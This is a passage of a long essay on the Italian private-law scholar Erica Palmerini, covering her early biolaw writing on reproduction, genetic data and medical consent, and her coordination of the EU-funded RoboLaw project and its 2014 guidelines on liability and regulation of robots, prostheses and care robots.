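# Erica Palmerini: private law, the RoboLaw project and the regulation of robots and AI

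## Legal training in Pisa and early work on medicine, genetics and the body

Erica Palmerini is an associate professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. She is best known for coordinating RoboLaw, a European research project on the law and ethics of robotics that published its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* in 2014. By then she had been publishing for sixteen years, mostly on embryos, patients, genetic tests, family law and compensation for injuries to a person's body or dignity.

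### Private law, liability and biolaw

Private law governs relations between private persons, including their contracts, families, property and claims for compensation. The rules on compensation are known as civil liability, or tort law in common-law countries, and differ mainly in what the victim has to prove. Liability ordinarily depends on fault, so a cyclist who jumps a red light and hits a pedestrian must pay because she was careless. Strict liability applies even without carelessness. Under the Italian Civil Code, the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by must pay even if he looked after it properly, unless he proves that a chance event beyond his control caused the bite. Product liability, which the EU has harmonised by directive, falls on the producer of a defective product. If faulty wiring in a kettle burns the buyer, she has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between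 them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

Italian law also distinguishes financial loss from non-pecuniary harm, such as suffering or humiliation. The Civil Code allows compensation for non-pecuniary harm only where the law provides for it. In 2003 Italy's highest courts interpreted this rule to also allow claims for injury to a right protected by the Constitution. Palmerini soon wrote about the results. Her Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna staff page, *Erica Palmerini*, lists studies from 2004 on damages for injury to identity and confidentiality, for injury to fundamental freedoms and human dignity, and for a ruined holiday.

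Biolaw is the law on medicine, genetics, reproduction, the human body and the end of life. Pizzetti (2025), in *Law and Life Science*, links its emergence to rapid progress in the life sciences and the development of digital technology over the same period. Much of biolaw is constitutional or criminal law, but a large part is private law. The private law topics are roughly those in the description of UPRA's bioethics course *Diritto Privato*: who counts as a subject of law, the rights of the person, what people may do with their own bodies, informed consent and the liability of doctors. Palmerini had written on all of these by 2011.

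### Pisa, Sant'Anna and Busnelli

Palmerini earned her law degree at the University of Pisa and her doctorate in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, according to the biography published by Sant'Anna. Sant'Anna is a small, separate public university in the same city. Its research ranges from law and politics to plant science, health science and robotics. Palmerini is an associate professor in its DIRPOLIS Institute (Diritto, Politica e Sviluppo, or law, politics and development), and she also teaches a course on private law and bioethics at the University of Pisa. The biography does not include dates for her degrees or her appointment as associate professor.

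Palmerini's first co-author was Francesco Donato Busnelli, a professor of civil law at Sant'Anna who worked on both fields she would later combine, liability and bioethics. The European University Institute Library's catalogue entry *Busnelli, Francesco Donato* lists his contributions to comparative European volumes on wrongfulness, causation and strict liability, and to an earlier one on damage from products. In 1998 he and Palmerini published "The Protection of Human Subjects in Medical Research". Ordinary medical law handles this problem badly because research volunteers accept a risk that may benefit only other people. The two then published a piece on cloning in 2000 and one on bioethics and private law in 2001, both listed by the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna.

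Busnelli's late lecture *Il concetto ambiguo di autodeterminazione dell'individuo e i principi costituzionali di libertà* (Busnelli and Rossi, 2024) gives an idea of his general outlook. It describes a shift in this century away from the Italian Constitution's conception of dignity, which sets duties of solidarity beside inviolable rights, and towards a more subjective idea of the individual. Palmerini's early titles point to the same tension, including "Autonomy v. responsibility in procreation" (2000), on English judges and caesarean sections, and "Choices about the body: the limits of the freedom to decide" (2005). This shared subject doesn't prove that she agreed with Busnelli. The school's list gives only the titles of most of her early work, so it rarely shows what she concluded.

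### Donor insemination and the missing statute

Several of Palmerini's early pieces are case notes, the commentaries that Italian law journals print alongside important judgments. The first ones listed by the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna deal with donor insemination. In these cases, a married couple agrees to use another man's sperm, a child is born, and the husband then asks a court to declare that he is not the father. The Civil Code presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child and let him disown the child if he proved that he was not. Its drafters had adultery and impotence in mind. If judges applied the rule literally, a husband could agree to donor insemination and then disown the child.

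In 1998 Palmerini published a note on a Naples court judgment, discussing the husband's consent to donor insemination and the liability that might follow from it. In 1999 she wrote about a Constitutional Court judgment from the previous year, which held that the rule on disowning children did not cover donor insemination and left it to Parliament to write one that did. Later she also wrote a note on a 1999 judgment of the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil cases, which filled the gap by ruling that a husband who had consented could not bring an action to disown the child.

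Until 2004, Italian judges had to decide cases on assisted reproduction without a statute. Another of Palmerini's 1999 notes, on embryos kept in the laboratory, is subtitled "in the absence of rules, recourse to principles". The 2004 statute confirmed that a husband who had consented to donor fertilisation could not disown the child, but it also banned the practice. The Constitutional Court struck down that ban in 2014, and Palma (2014) wrote soon afterwards that the available techniques made it urgent to clarify the legal status of the unborn. Palmerini had meanwhile followed the statute's first court cases, including a 2007 judgment from Cagliari on the genetic testing of embryos.

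### Who may know a genetic test result

Her 2004 book, *Informazione genetica e tutela della persona* (Genetic information and the protection of the person), covers the legal implications of genetic analyses, according to its subtitle. She returned to genetic information in the project "Genetic identity and disabilities: the protection against discrimination in civil law", which the Italian research ministry funded from 2007 to 2009.

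Suppose a healthy woman of thirty-five has a genetic test that shows a variant linked to breast cancer. The result means that her risk is higher than other women's, but it is not a diagnosis, and she may never fall ill. It also partly concerns other people, since her sister may well carry the same variant, and it will be just as true in forty years. For reasons like these, lawyers ask whether genetic data need stricter rules than other health data. Tonutti's doctoral thesis at Bologna devotes a section to this question.

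The woman has a right to know the result and a right to refuse it. Monducci (2010), in *La tutela dell'informazione genetica*, counts this right not to know, along with a right to genetic identity, among a fourth generation of rights that biotechnology has given rise to. The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, also protects the wish not to know. But the right is awkward to enforce, because asking the sister whether she wants to hear about a family risk already reveals that there is one.

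If the sister does want to know, protecting her health may conflict with the tested person's confidentiality. Italy's data protection authority set out a compromise in its 2019 rules. Relatives who ask may receive a result that is useful for their treatment, prevention or reproductive choices if the person tested agrees. Without her agreement, they may receive it only if it is indispensable to avoid harm to their health.

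Using a genetic test result is a separate issue from knowing it. The authority regulated genetic data in a general authorisation of 2007, which D'Andrea records should have lapsed at the end of 2008 but stayed in force through repeated extensions. It covered tests for susceptibility to common diseases and tests that predict a patient's response to a drug. Consent is a weak safeguard in employment, because job applicants who need the work are likely to give it. The 2019 rules therefore forbid employers to use genetic data to judge someone's fitness for a job, even with that person's consent. Trojsi had earlier found, in *«Biodiritto del lavoro» e tutela antidiscriminatoria*, that workers' existing protections were few and not fully satisfactory, and had proposed anti-discrimination rules to protect workers.

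Insurance is more disputed. Some argue that insurers should be free to treat genetic test results like any other medical information, because otherwise people who know they are at high risk will buy more cover and everyone else will pay for it. Others argue that people who fear higher premiums may avoid tests that could save their lives, and that nobody chooses their genes. The Oviedo Convention bans discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage and allows predictive tests only for health purposes or health research, so insurers cannot demand a test. The treaty is less clear about results that an applicant already has.

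Suppose a clinic passes the woman's result to her employer and she loses a promotion. When Palmerini's book came out, Italy's new data protection code treated handling personal data like a dangerous activity. Anyone who caused damage this way had to pay compensation, including for non-pecuniary harm, unless they proved they had taken every suitable measure to avoid it. Today the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a similar claim, and a controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

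So the law doesn't require the woman to prove carelessness. She still has to show that the disclosure led to the lost promotion, and few employers will put that reason in writing. Money also can't restore her privacy or undo what her sister has learned. This seems to me the weak point of compensation in this field, because it works best for measurable, traceable losses, and those caused by genetic discrimination are often neither.

 

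Perri (2024) still lists genetic discrimination among the new forms of unequal treatment that persist despite anti-discrimination laws.

### Consent, the body and unwanted birth

Palmerini's 2008 article in the *Rivista di diritto civile* concerns the care of people who lack capacity and the protection of their identity in medical decisions. A few months earlier, the Court of Cassation had ruled on the case of Eluana Englaro, who had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1992. Her father, who was also her guardian, wanted her tube feeding to stop. The court allowed a guardian to ask for this if the patient's condition was irreversible and if clear evidence of her earlier statements, character and way of life showed that she would have refused. On this view, the guardian reconstructs the patient's decision rather than making his own. The evidence is hard to find because healthy young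 people seldom speak carefully about such things.

Her 2009 essay, listed by the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, places "the circulation of the body" between the market and the principle that the body is not property. People may donate blood and, under strict conditions, a kidney, but they may not sell a kidney. Defenders of the ban cite dignity and the pressure a market would put on the poor. Critics reply that people die waiting for organs, and that everyone involved in a transplant is paid except the donor. Sommaggio, who sets out both sides along with proposals for incentives, calls Italian law on the subject close to schizophrenic, even though Parliament raised the penalties for organ trading in 2016.

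In 2010 Palmerini wrote about the non-pecuniary harm that a patient suffers when a doctor does not obtain informed consent. The puzzling case is one in which the surgeon operates well but has not explained the risks. The Court of Cassation held that year that if a complication follows that no skill could have prevented, the patient can recover for the damage to health only by proving that she would have refused the operation had she been properly informed. Losing the choice can itself be a separate harm if it is serious enough.

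Unwanted birth involves all these questions, and Palmerini wrote about it for two decades. In these cases, a doctor negligently misses a serious condition in a fetus, the mother loses the chance to end the pregnancy, and a disabled child is born. Italian courts had long compensated the parents, but there was a dispute over whether the child, who would otherwise not have been born, could also recover damages. Palmerini commented in 2001 on the French judgment that granted such a child damages, and in 2005 on an Italian one that refused them, under the title "Life as damage? No..., yes..., it depends". Her 2011 note described liability for unwanted birth as a "subsystem" whose rules differ from those of medical liability in general.

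In 2012 the Court of Cassation changed course and allowed the child's claim. As Iuliani (2013) reconstructs the reasoning in *Gli equivoci della giurisprudenza creativa*, the court held that the choice to end a pregnancy belongs to the mother alone, but that the law protects it partly for the sake of the unborn child. The court thought it unnecessary to decide whether the unborn child was a legal subject, since the law can protect something without giving it rights. In its view, the harm lay in living with a disability, and the doctor's error had led to it. Iuliani rejects the argument because an interest that only the mother can exercise is really her own, and because the only way to protect the child's health here would have been to prevent the child's birth. Palmerini, in the title of her comment on the judgment, described it as the court's "rethinking". The court's full bench rejected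 the child's claim in 2015.

Busnelli took a firmer position on legal status. In a 2001 passage that Iuliani quotes, he held that the unborn child is a subject under the Constitution, with rights to life, health, identity and dignity, but acquires legal capacity, and with it property rights, only at birth. His joint work with Palmerini that year does not show that she shared this view.

Her biography lists "genetics, neuroscience and robotics" together as a single research interest. A closer connection between her biolaw and her later work can be inferred only from the legal problems they share, such as those raised by a robotic prosthesis. The patient must consent to risks that even the makers may not fully know. If someone damages the prosthesis, a court has to decide whether they damaged property or injured a body. The prosthesis may also affect the patient's identity by changing how they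 move or act, and when it fails, someone has to decide whether the surgeon, the manufacturer or nobody should pay.

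## How the RoboLaw project was organised and what Palmerini did in it

### From a refuse robot to a European project

Palmerini (2017), in *Robótica y derecho*, traces RoboLaw to a collaboration between lawyers and engineers that began with the legal problems of single robots and later turned to the benefits and risks of robotics in general. Peccioli, a small town in the province of Pisa, let one of these robots collect rubbish on its streets as a trial. Engineers had developed it in DustBot, a European project on robots for cleaning towns that ran from 2006 to 2009.

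The European Commission's Science in Society programme funded RoboLaw. The *Project Description* lists the project under a 2011 call, in a topic on regulating emerging scientific and technological developments. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the applicants proposed to study "(bio-)robotics", such as bionics, neural interfaces and nanotechnologies. They promised to focus especially on human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities beyond those that treatment would restore.

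Palmerini does not explain in her 2017 article how she came to coordinate the project. One reason may be that its subject, which included bionic limbs and neural implants, was close to her earlier work on the body. Another may be that her school, Sant'Anna, had both lawyers and a BioRobotics Institute taking part.

The project started on 1 March 2012 and was planned to last twenty-four months. It ended on 31 May 2014 according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the EU's project record, though Tilburg University's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe* gives 30 June. The EU record lists a total cost of €1,908,342, of which the Commission contributed €1,497,966. The figure of €1.4 million in *The Economist*'s report, which Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014) reproduces, is slightly too low.

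| Partner | EU contribution | Main documented work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sant'Anna, Pisa | €659,366 | Coordination, the taxonomy of robots, and the studies of prostheses, care robots and (with Munich) surgical robots |
| Tilburg University | €454,600 | Survey of existing law and the study of automated cars |
| University of Reading | €159,600 | Host city of the first stakeholder meeting |
| LMU Munich | €143,278 | Human enhancement and surgical robots |
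| Humboldt University, Berlin | €81,122 | Early work on human enhancement |

Humboldt's researchers launched a journal issue on enhancement in March 2013 and then handed it over to Munich. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017) named only the other four partners in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*. They also called RoboLaw the first project devoted entirely to law and robotics to be funded by the Commission's research programmes. The word "entirely" matters because Corselli (2022), in *Tecnologie robotiche e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, starts his account of European work on the subject with an earlier project, euRobotics.

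### Palmerini and her collaborators

Palmerini's project manager was Pericle Salvini of the BioRobotics Institute, who also drew up the taxonomy of robots. According to Robohub's *Ethical, social and legal issues with Pericle Salvini* (2013), he took a degree in languages, with a thesis on theatre and technologies, and then a master's in theatre studies. Andrea Bertolini, a specialist in private law with a doctorate from Sant'Anna, wrote the Guidelines' chapter on prostheses. Bertolini and Palmerini (2014), a paper for the European Parliament on regulating robotics, was mainly his work.

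At Tilburg, Ronald Leenes was first author of the survey of existing law, and Bert-Jaap Koops worked on theories of technology regulation and on the language of the enhancement debate. Federica Lucivero edited a book on that debate with Anton Vedder. Fiorella Battaglia, the project's contact in Munich, wrote its philosophical report on enhancement with Antonio Carnevale.

Palmerini opened the first workshop, in Pisa in June 2012, according to the programme in Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *RoboLaw*. She and Elettra Stradella then edited the resulting book, *Law and technology* (2013), in which lawyers and philosophers discuss how to regulate innovation. Palmerini wrote the first chapter, *The interplay between law and technology, or the RoboLaw project in context* (2013). She and Salvini gave *The Economist* an interview that summer, which RoboLaw (2013) announced on its website. Her name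 comes first on the Guidelines, but her share of the text is harder to establish because the project's final report credits the case studies to universities, not individuals.

### What the law already covered

The 2012 workshop dealt with the fact that private standards bodies, rather than parliaments, write much of the detailed regulation of machines, a problem that affects all new technologies. An engineer who builds an industrial robot, for example, works to ISO 10218, an international safety standard. Palmerini describes the project's concerns about whether the bodies that write such standards have democratic legitimacy, whether the standards' contents are accessible and impartial, and how following or ignoring a standard affects a manufacturer's liability.

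The team then surveyed international, European and national law, and tested three cases under the laws of countries including Italy, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. They found no legislation specific to robots, but plenty of legislation that applied to them. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* groups that legislation under five themes.

The first theme was health, safety, consumer and environmental law. The team expected a new wave of safety rules because robots in hospitals and kitchens operate around untrained people in unpredictable surroundings, whereas factory robots work in controlled spaces with trained staff.

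The team concluded that a robot could not be liable, but its manufacturer, owner or user could. Any of them might be at fault for failing to prevent behaviour they could have foreseen. They might also be strictly liable if the robot counted as a dangerous object or a defective product. The difficulty was proving the cause of an accident, which might be the hardware, software that had learned since leaving the factory, a sensor or something unexpected in the room.

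Intellectual property raised fewer problems. Patents and copyright protected robots much as they protected other inventions, although the law was unclear on who, if anyone, owned the copyright in a work that a robot produced. Data protection law also applied to robots that recorded people, and the robot's owner would usually be responsible for complying. Designers could build in encryption or a screen for asking consent. Compliance would be harder for a tiny device that could not communicate with the people around it.

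The last theme was the capacity to perform legal transactions. If a care robot orders medicine for a patient, the law treats the robot as a tool and attributes the purchase to a human being. The team thought legislators could in theory give robots legal personality, as they had for companies, but would first have to settle how a robot could own property and who would represent it in court. The debate over "electronic personhood" became much more intense after the project ended.

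### No single definition and no single code

The RoboLaw team decided against a restrictive definition of "robot" because each obvious criterion excluded something that engineers call a robot. Requiring autonomy would exclude surgical robots, which follow the surgeon's hand movements. Requiring a physical body would exclude "softbots", programs that act on someone's behalf, and requiring human likeness would exclude almost all factory robots.

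Salvini's taxonomy instead classified each machine by five features: what it is made of, how independent it is of human control, what task it performs, where it works and how it interacts with people. A surgical robot and a driverless car differ greatly in autonomy, while a care robot stands out for its close contact with a vulnerable person. These differences affect which legal problems arise.

Palmerini reports broad agreement among engineers that robots sense their surroundings, process the data and act on the result. But she notes that a refrigerator does something similar when it detects a rise in temperature and starts its motor. For her, the difference is mainly one of complexity. Leenes and colleagues later proposed another test, the ability to execute a program to carry out a task, and accepted that a traffic light would pass it. That test may be good engineering, but it is of little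 use as a legal category because traffic lights and robotic surgeons do not need the same rules.

The same variety was a reason not to write a single code. According to CORDIS, the team thought that some applications might need their own rules, while "smart adaptation of existing laws" would probably be enough for many others. Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) rejects the idea of a legal vacuum, arguing that existing rules on liability, property and contract would apply, even if they fitted badly, to something as new as a time machine as soon as someone invented it.

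The alternative was a functional, case-by-case approach. A lawyer asks what a machine does, for whom and in what setting, then checks whether the existing rules produce acceptable results there. If they don't, the lawyer proposes a change for that use. This avoids writing rules for machines that may never exist, but two devices with similar faults may end up under different liability rules, and manufacturers of a device that nobody has studied get little guidance.

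### Ethics and the people consulted

The researchers were also wary of general schemes in their ethical analysis. They mapped the public and academic arguments about a given robot and examined the values its designers had built into it, rather than deriving answers from one moral theory. They wanted to improve democratic discussion of the technology, and regarded experts as only one party to that discussion.

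They took the same approach to enhancement. In their report, Battaglia and Carnevale criticised the stalemate between "transhumanists", who welcome enhancement, and "bioconservatives", who oppose it. They offered no new definition of enhancement and called for a public debate about which uses people would accept. In a separate chapter, Koops examined the metaphors in that debate. He argued that someone who pictures therapy and enhancement as two territories will look for a border between them, while someone who pictures a slippery slope will want to stop at the top.

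The lawyers used two tests from Responsible Research and Innovation, an EU research policy. An innovation should be ethically acceptable, and it should meet a social need. The team drew the fairly bold conclusion from the second test that technologies that help disabled or vulnerable people might deserve special legal treatment. Much of what the Guidelines propose on healthcare is based on this conclusion.

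Under the policy, researchers should also involve the people affected. The project sent out online questionnaires and held three stakeholder meetings, in Reading (June 2013), Munich (October 2013) and Pisa (January 2014). The Munich meeting brought together insurers, car companies, trade unions, robotic surgeons and associations of cyborgs (people with technology built into their bodies). The organisers mainly wanted to know which technologies and services the lawyers should deal with first. Attendance was largely by invitation, so the meetings were closer to expert consultation than to the broad public debate the ethicists had in mind.

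### The Guidelines and their four case studies

The team published the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later. As Leenes and colleagues point out, regulation of this kind is aimed at the people who design, build and work with robots. Live Science's *Robot Laws* misleadingly compared the guidelines with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots themselves not to harm people and to obey orders.

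The Guidelines cover automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. The team chose these technologies because they were close to use, raised new questions and would have a large social impact. Three of the four belong to healthcare, where the researchers saw an ageing population, a shortage of carers and a strong case for EU action.

Tilburg wrote the study of automated cars. In the ethical part, the researchers argued that a society might sometimes put privacy, equality, freedom or even the pleasure of driving ahead of safety. In the legal part, they examined whether product liability would discourage manufacturers. As cars take over from drivers, more accidents may look like product failures rather than human mistakes, which would shift claims towards manufacturers. The researchers considered this chilling effect "a distinct possibility" and recommended looking seriously at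 Sweden's first-party motor insurance, under which people injured in a car claim from that car's insurer without first having to establish who caused the crash. They thought insurance could reduce the chilling effect and still leave manufacturers with a reason to build safe cars.

Sant'Anna and Munich studied surgical robots, mainly the da Vinci system. The surgeon sits at a console and moves three instruments and a camera inside the patient, while a computer filters out hand tremor. The surgeon gets poor feedback through touch, which makes it harder to tell a tumour from healthy tissue. The EU directive then in force covered the safety of the device but not the competence of the person using it. The study recommended special training, a final exam and a European certificate.

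Leenes and colleagues argue that requiring training in advance may be more appropriate than relying on liability for mistakes to make surgeons train properly, because a badly performed operation can kill. The surgeons whom the project interviewed agreed. This seems the most practical of the Guidelines' proposals, because it fixes an identifiable gap and needs no theory of what a robot is. The study also criticised the lack of effective competition in the market and proposed policies to help the technology spread.

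Sant'Anna wrote the study of care robots, which might bring patients medicine, help them bathe or remind them of appointments. Supporters hope the robots will let older people live more independently and relieve their families. Opponents fear that patients will become isolated or dependent on machines, and lose dignity as a result. The study dealt with safety, liability and public acceptance. A robot that lifts a frail patient out of bed, for example, can injure him badly if it detects his position incorrectly. CORDIS includes care robots among the healthcare technologies for which the project proposed special liability rules.

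### Prostheses as a test of the method

Sant'Anna also wrote the prosthesis study. The Guidelines lean towards treating an artificial limb as part of the body rather than as property. On this view, a shop or an office should not be able to make someone remove a robotic limb or switch it off, except perhaps for safety. The police should need the same justification to search the limb as to search her body, and this protection should cover any data the limb records.

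But a prosthesis is also a product. Suppose a man with a robotic hand is pouring boiling water when the fingers open, and he scalds his leg. A sensor may have misread the signal from his muscles, or the software may have misinterpreted it. The clinic may have fitted the hand badly, or he may have tensed the wrong muscle. To prove a defect in a product liability claim, he would need expert evidence, which could cost more than he would win.

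The same rule can deter the manufacturer. Its customers will cook, drive and carry children with the hand, so it cannot foresee every kind of accident. If it sells only a few hundred hands, it has few sales to spread the cost of a serious claim across, and insurers have little past experience to base a premium on. The firm may postpone the launch or weaken the grip. A weaker hand might cause fewer injuries but would be less useful to the man who needs it.

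Even if users can rarely prove their claims, manufacturers still face a small chance of a ruinous judgment. A firm can add a known cost to its price, but it cannot easily budget for that risk.

Bertolini has considered a no-fault scheme, partly funded by the state, as an alternative. In a simple version, the man would have to show that the hand had injured him, but not that it was defective. A fund would pay him promptly, and the manufacturer would know its contribution in advance. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* makes the general point that it often makes sense to separate keeping products safe from compensating victims. Safety would then depend more on certification and technical standards.

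The scheme would not remove every dispute, because someone would still have to decide whether the hand had failed or the man had spilled the water. It could also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to prevent accidents, unless the fund charged more to firms with poor safety records. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Bertolini justifies public support partly by citing the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which may require states to encourage such devices.

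The case for reform depends on a prediction about how manufacturers will behave. Bertolini's analysis was openly prospective and did not rest on a count of prostheses that companies had abandoned for fear of being sued. Corselli compared European and American liability law and concluded that both had sufficient tools for new technologies, at least for the time being. Even if he is right about the law in general, the burnt man would still have trouble proving his claim, and that is the stronger reason for considering a no-fault scheme.

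Enhancement was prominent in the original proposal, but it appears in the Guidelines mainly as an extension of the prosthesis study. The motors in an artificial arm can be stronger than human muscles, so a rule written for patients may later apply to people who simply want a stronger arm. The researchers recognised that their proposals could influence how the law later treats such people, but they left most of that question open.

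### Publications and the 2013 award

The final report records sixteen journal articles, eleven chapters in edited books, four edited journal issues, four books in the project's own series, twenty-six conference presentations and a doctoral dissertation. It gave 2015 as the expected publication date for the article summarising the project's conclusions, but Leenes, Palmerini and their four co-authors published it in March 2017.

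In November 2013 RoboLaw won a World Technology Award in the law category, though accounts differ on who the winner was. The final report refers to a prize won by Palmerini as coordinator, while her Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna biography credits the project. The school's press release, *Al “premio Oscar” della tecnologia l’unica vincitrice di un’università italiana* (2013), calls her the winner but adds that she won as coordinator. Palmerini herself described the award as recognition for the whole consortium. It came ten months before the Guidelines set out the project's final recommendations, so the judges were rewarding its aims and early work.

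## Her case for a European framework and her doubts about a law of robots

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked Palmerini and Bertolini for a paper on robotics for its workshop of 24 September 2014. Their paper, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe", appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014). According to a footnote, Palmerini wrote the chapters on Europe's role, fundamental rights and human enhancement, and a section on healthcare robots. Bertolini wrote the rest, including all the detailed proposals on liability.

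### Why soft law is not enough

The two lawyers give different reasons for EU action. Bertolini's main reason is economic competition. He argues that robots will reach Europe anyway, and that if the EU acts late, those robots will follow the standards of countries such as China or South Korea. South Korea passed a law to promote intelligent robots in 2008. He overstates the danger, because the EU can require imported machines to meet its own rules before they are sold there, as it already does with medical devices.

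Palmerini starts from how engineers develop the technology. Research teams often span several countries, so a national statute reaches only part of their work. Products also keep changing after launch, and a statute that fits a robot today may not fit it in five years. Both facts favour soft law, meaning codes, standards and recommendations that are not legally binding. Expert bodies can revise a standard without waiting for a parliament, and people in a trade are more likely to accept a code they adopted themselves. Soft law can also influence court cases, since a judge deciding whether a manufacturer was careless may ask whether it followed the relevant standard.

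But a code for many countries has to suit many legal systems. Its drafters can keep it so general that nobody objects, or limit it to technical safety details. Either way, they avoid the ethical disputes. Compliance is also voluntary, which leaves manufacturers and users without much legal certainty. Palmerini reports that researchers and manufacturers could not properly judge their risks and duties without a clearer legal analysis.

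Technical standards cover only some of the problems robots raise. A standard can limit how hard a care robot's arm may press on a patient, but it will not settle whether the patient's daughter may watch him through the robot's camera. Palmerini thinks bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are right to concentrate on safety, but she doubts that private rule-makers would put constitutional values ahead of their own interests.

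She therefore proposes a common European framework. One part could be a voluntary code like the one the European Commission recommended in 2008 for research in nanoscience and nanotechnology. A robot that complied with the code would count as safe and ethically acceptable, and so fit for sale across the EU. She thinks the EU may also need binding rules on liability, privacy, safety standards and staff qualifications.

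The proposed code is hard to reconcile with her criticism of soft law. Its drafters would have to state what makes a robot ethically acceptable, which she expects the drafters of such codes to avoid. The promise of access to the whole EU market might persuade firms to comply, but it would also make the code work much like legislation that no parliament had voted on.

### Rights as limits and as reasons for support

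In Palmerini's framework, fundamental rights limit what people may build and do. Designers should protect dignity, identity, health and privacy from the start, and if neither careful design nor warnings to users can prevent a robot from violating these values, nobody should produce it. She accepts that a ban or a moratorium might support that duty. Courts and legislators may also need to extend existing rights to cover new kinds of attack, such as hacking an implant.

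Legislators can also use rights to choose which technologies to support. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects access to healthcare, the rights of older people and the integration of people with disabilities. In Palmerini's view, rules should favour robots that serve these rights, so that firms have an incentive to develop them.

Healthcare robots show why she needs both ideas, because a care robot that helps an older man stay at home can also record his habits. She wants stricter safety standards for these robots than for general products, because a frail or impaired user may be unable to stop a robot that behaves unexpectedly. She also wants public incentives, because private investors do not find the sector attractive enough. Existing trial procedures are another obstacle because regulators designed them mainly for medicines.

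The approach gives legislators no guidance on what to do when rights conflict. It also does not clearly limit how many technologies deserve support, since driverless cars and good lifts both help disabled people. Leenes and colleagues, including Palmerini, later acknowledged part of this problem, warning that governments constantly trade rights off against one another and that aims such as security tend to take priority.

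### Implants and human enhancement

Shared European principles give even less guidance on enhancement. Palmerini accepts that the distinction between enhancement and therapy is unreliable, because it assumes objective standards of health and normal functioning, and views of both change over time. Some treatments also do more than restore patients to health. Yet she thinks the law cannot simply drop the distinction, if only because health services and insurers use it to decide what to pay for.

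Palmerini is wary of leaving enhancement entirely to individual choice, though people increasingly see changing their bodies as a right, part of the freedom to shape their own identity. Each person's choice affects others. If most surgeons in a hospital had implants that steadied their hands, the rest might feel obliged to get them too. She wants the law to protect people who refuse, and points to deaf people who decline cochlear implants because they see deafness as part of who they are.

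Some of her other arguments are weaker. She rejects collective wellbeing as a decisive guide, partly because new devices always create new vulnerabilities, such as dependence on the device. A utilitarian could count those vulnerabilities as harms and weigh them against the benefits. She also interprets dignity as protecting each person's uniqueness, so that it opposes interventions that make people more alike. On that view, dignity would allow some rather strange enhancements because they make people less alike. For example, Neil Harbisson, whom Leenes and colleagues discuss, has an antenna fixed into his skull that turns colours into sound, including colours outside the normal human range.

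Her practical case for EU involvement is stronger. She concedes that enhancement seems to fall outside the EU's direct powers, but national rules would soon conflict. If one country bans a procedure and its neighbour allows it, it is unclear whether the neighbour's clinics may advertise across the border, or whether the first country may turn away a citizen who has had the procedure abroad. Palmerini compares the advertising problem to a 1991 European Court of Justice case about Irish student groups that distributed information about British abortion clinics. In 2014 she asked only for public debate, research funding and EU guidelines.

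Her 2015 article, "A Legal Perspective on Bodily Implants for Therapy and Enhancement", is about the devices themselves, and Leenes and colleagues cite it for an overview of the gaps in European law. EU rules on medical devices covered products meant to restore health, so an implant sold purely for enhancement could escape them. The rules on clinical testing were thin compared with those for medicines. Implants that connect to a network were also open to attack, and the group thought the EU had responded more slowly and less well than the United States. In April 2017 the EU adopted a regulation that brought some devices without a medical purpose under its medical device rules.

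Palmerini has continued to write on the subject. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists a 2017 essay on the changing body and the "posthuman" and a 2024 piece on human enhancement "between ideology and market".

### Four dilemmas

In an article of March 2017, Palmerini, Leenes and their colleagues organised the project's conclusions around four dilemmas. They matched each dilemma to a way of influencing behaviour that the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig had identified: law, markets, social norms and the design of technology. They share the article's positions, though its pages on soft law closely follow Palmerini's 2014 chapter.

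Legislators have to make a law general enough to survive technical change but precise enough for people to know their rights and duties. The EU's old directive on medical devices was so general that it treated a surgical robot no differently from a scalpel.

In markets, the difficulty is to encourage innovation without exposing people to unreasonable risks. The group again considered whether liability might discourage the development of driverless cars. In 1994 the United States restricted lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft, and accidents then fell. Leenes and colleagues cite research that attributes the fall to greater care by the aircraft's users, but passengers in a driverless car have little chance to be more careful. Liability also does not deter every manufacturer. In October 2015 Volvo's head announced that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars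 was in autonomous mode.

Regulators must also decide whether to follow social norms or try to change them. Many people feel threatened by robots that replace nurses or drivers, while governments may want more automation to improve safety or efficiency. Careful design can sometimes reduce the conflict. In one experimental smart home for a man with dementia, the system turned off the cooker if he left it on, but he could override it.

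Enforcing rules through design raises a conflict between effectiveness and legitimacy. For example, a care robot's camera could automatically blur faces to protect visitors' privacy. This would be far more reliable than asking people to respect a rule, but the designer would have made the rule without consulting the visitors, who might never learn that it existed. Fixed rules can also be too rigid, since a robot needs to recognise faces to tell a nurse from a burglar.

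The group proposed basing regulation on fundamental rights and using soft law only as a supplement. It also recommended revising rules more often, through periodic evaluations and "sunset clauses" that make a rule expire unless legislators renew it. This is a shift in emphasis from Palmerini's 2014 chapters, which treated legal certainty as a central reason for EU action. The group admitted that flexible rules weaken certainty and that industry may capture the revision process.

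Leenes and colleagues saw no place for a "law of the horse", a phrase the American judge Frank Easterbrook used in 1996 to mock the idea of a separate law of cyberspace. Courts decide plenty of cases about horses that kick people or fall ill after a sale, but he argued that lawyers learn more from studying injury and contract law in general than from collecting cases about horses. Leenes and colleagues thought robots needed a "mosaic" of general and specific measures.

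### The Parliament's resolution and her response

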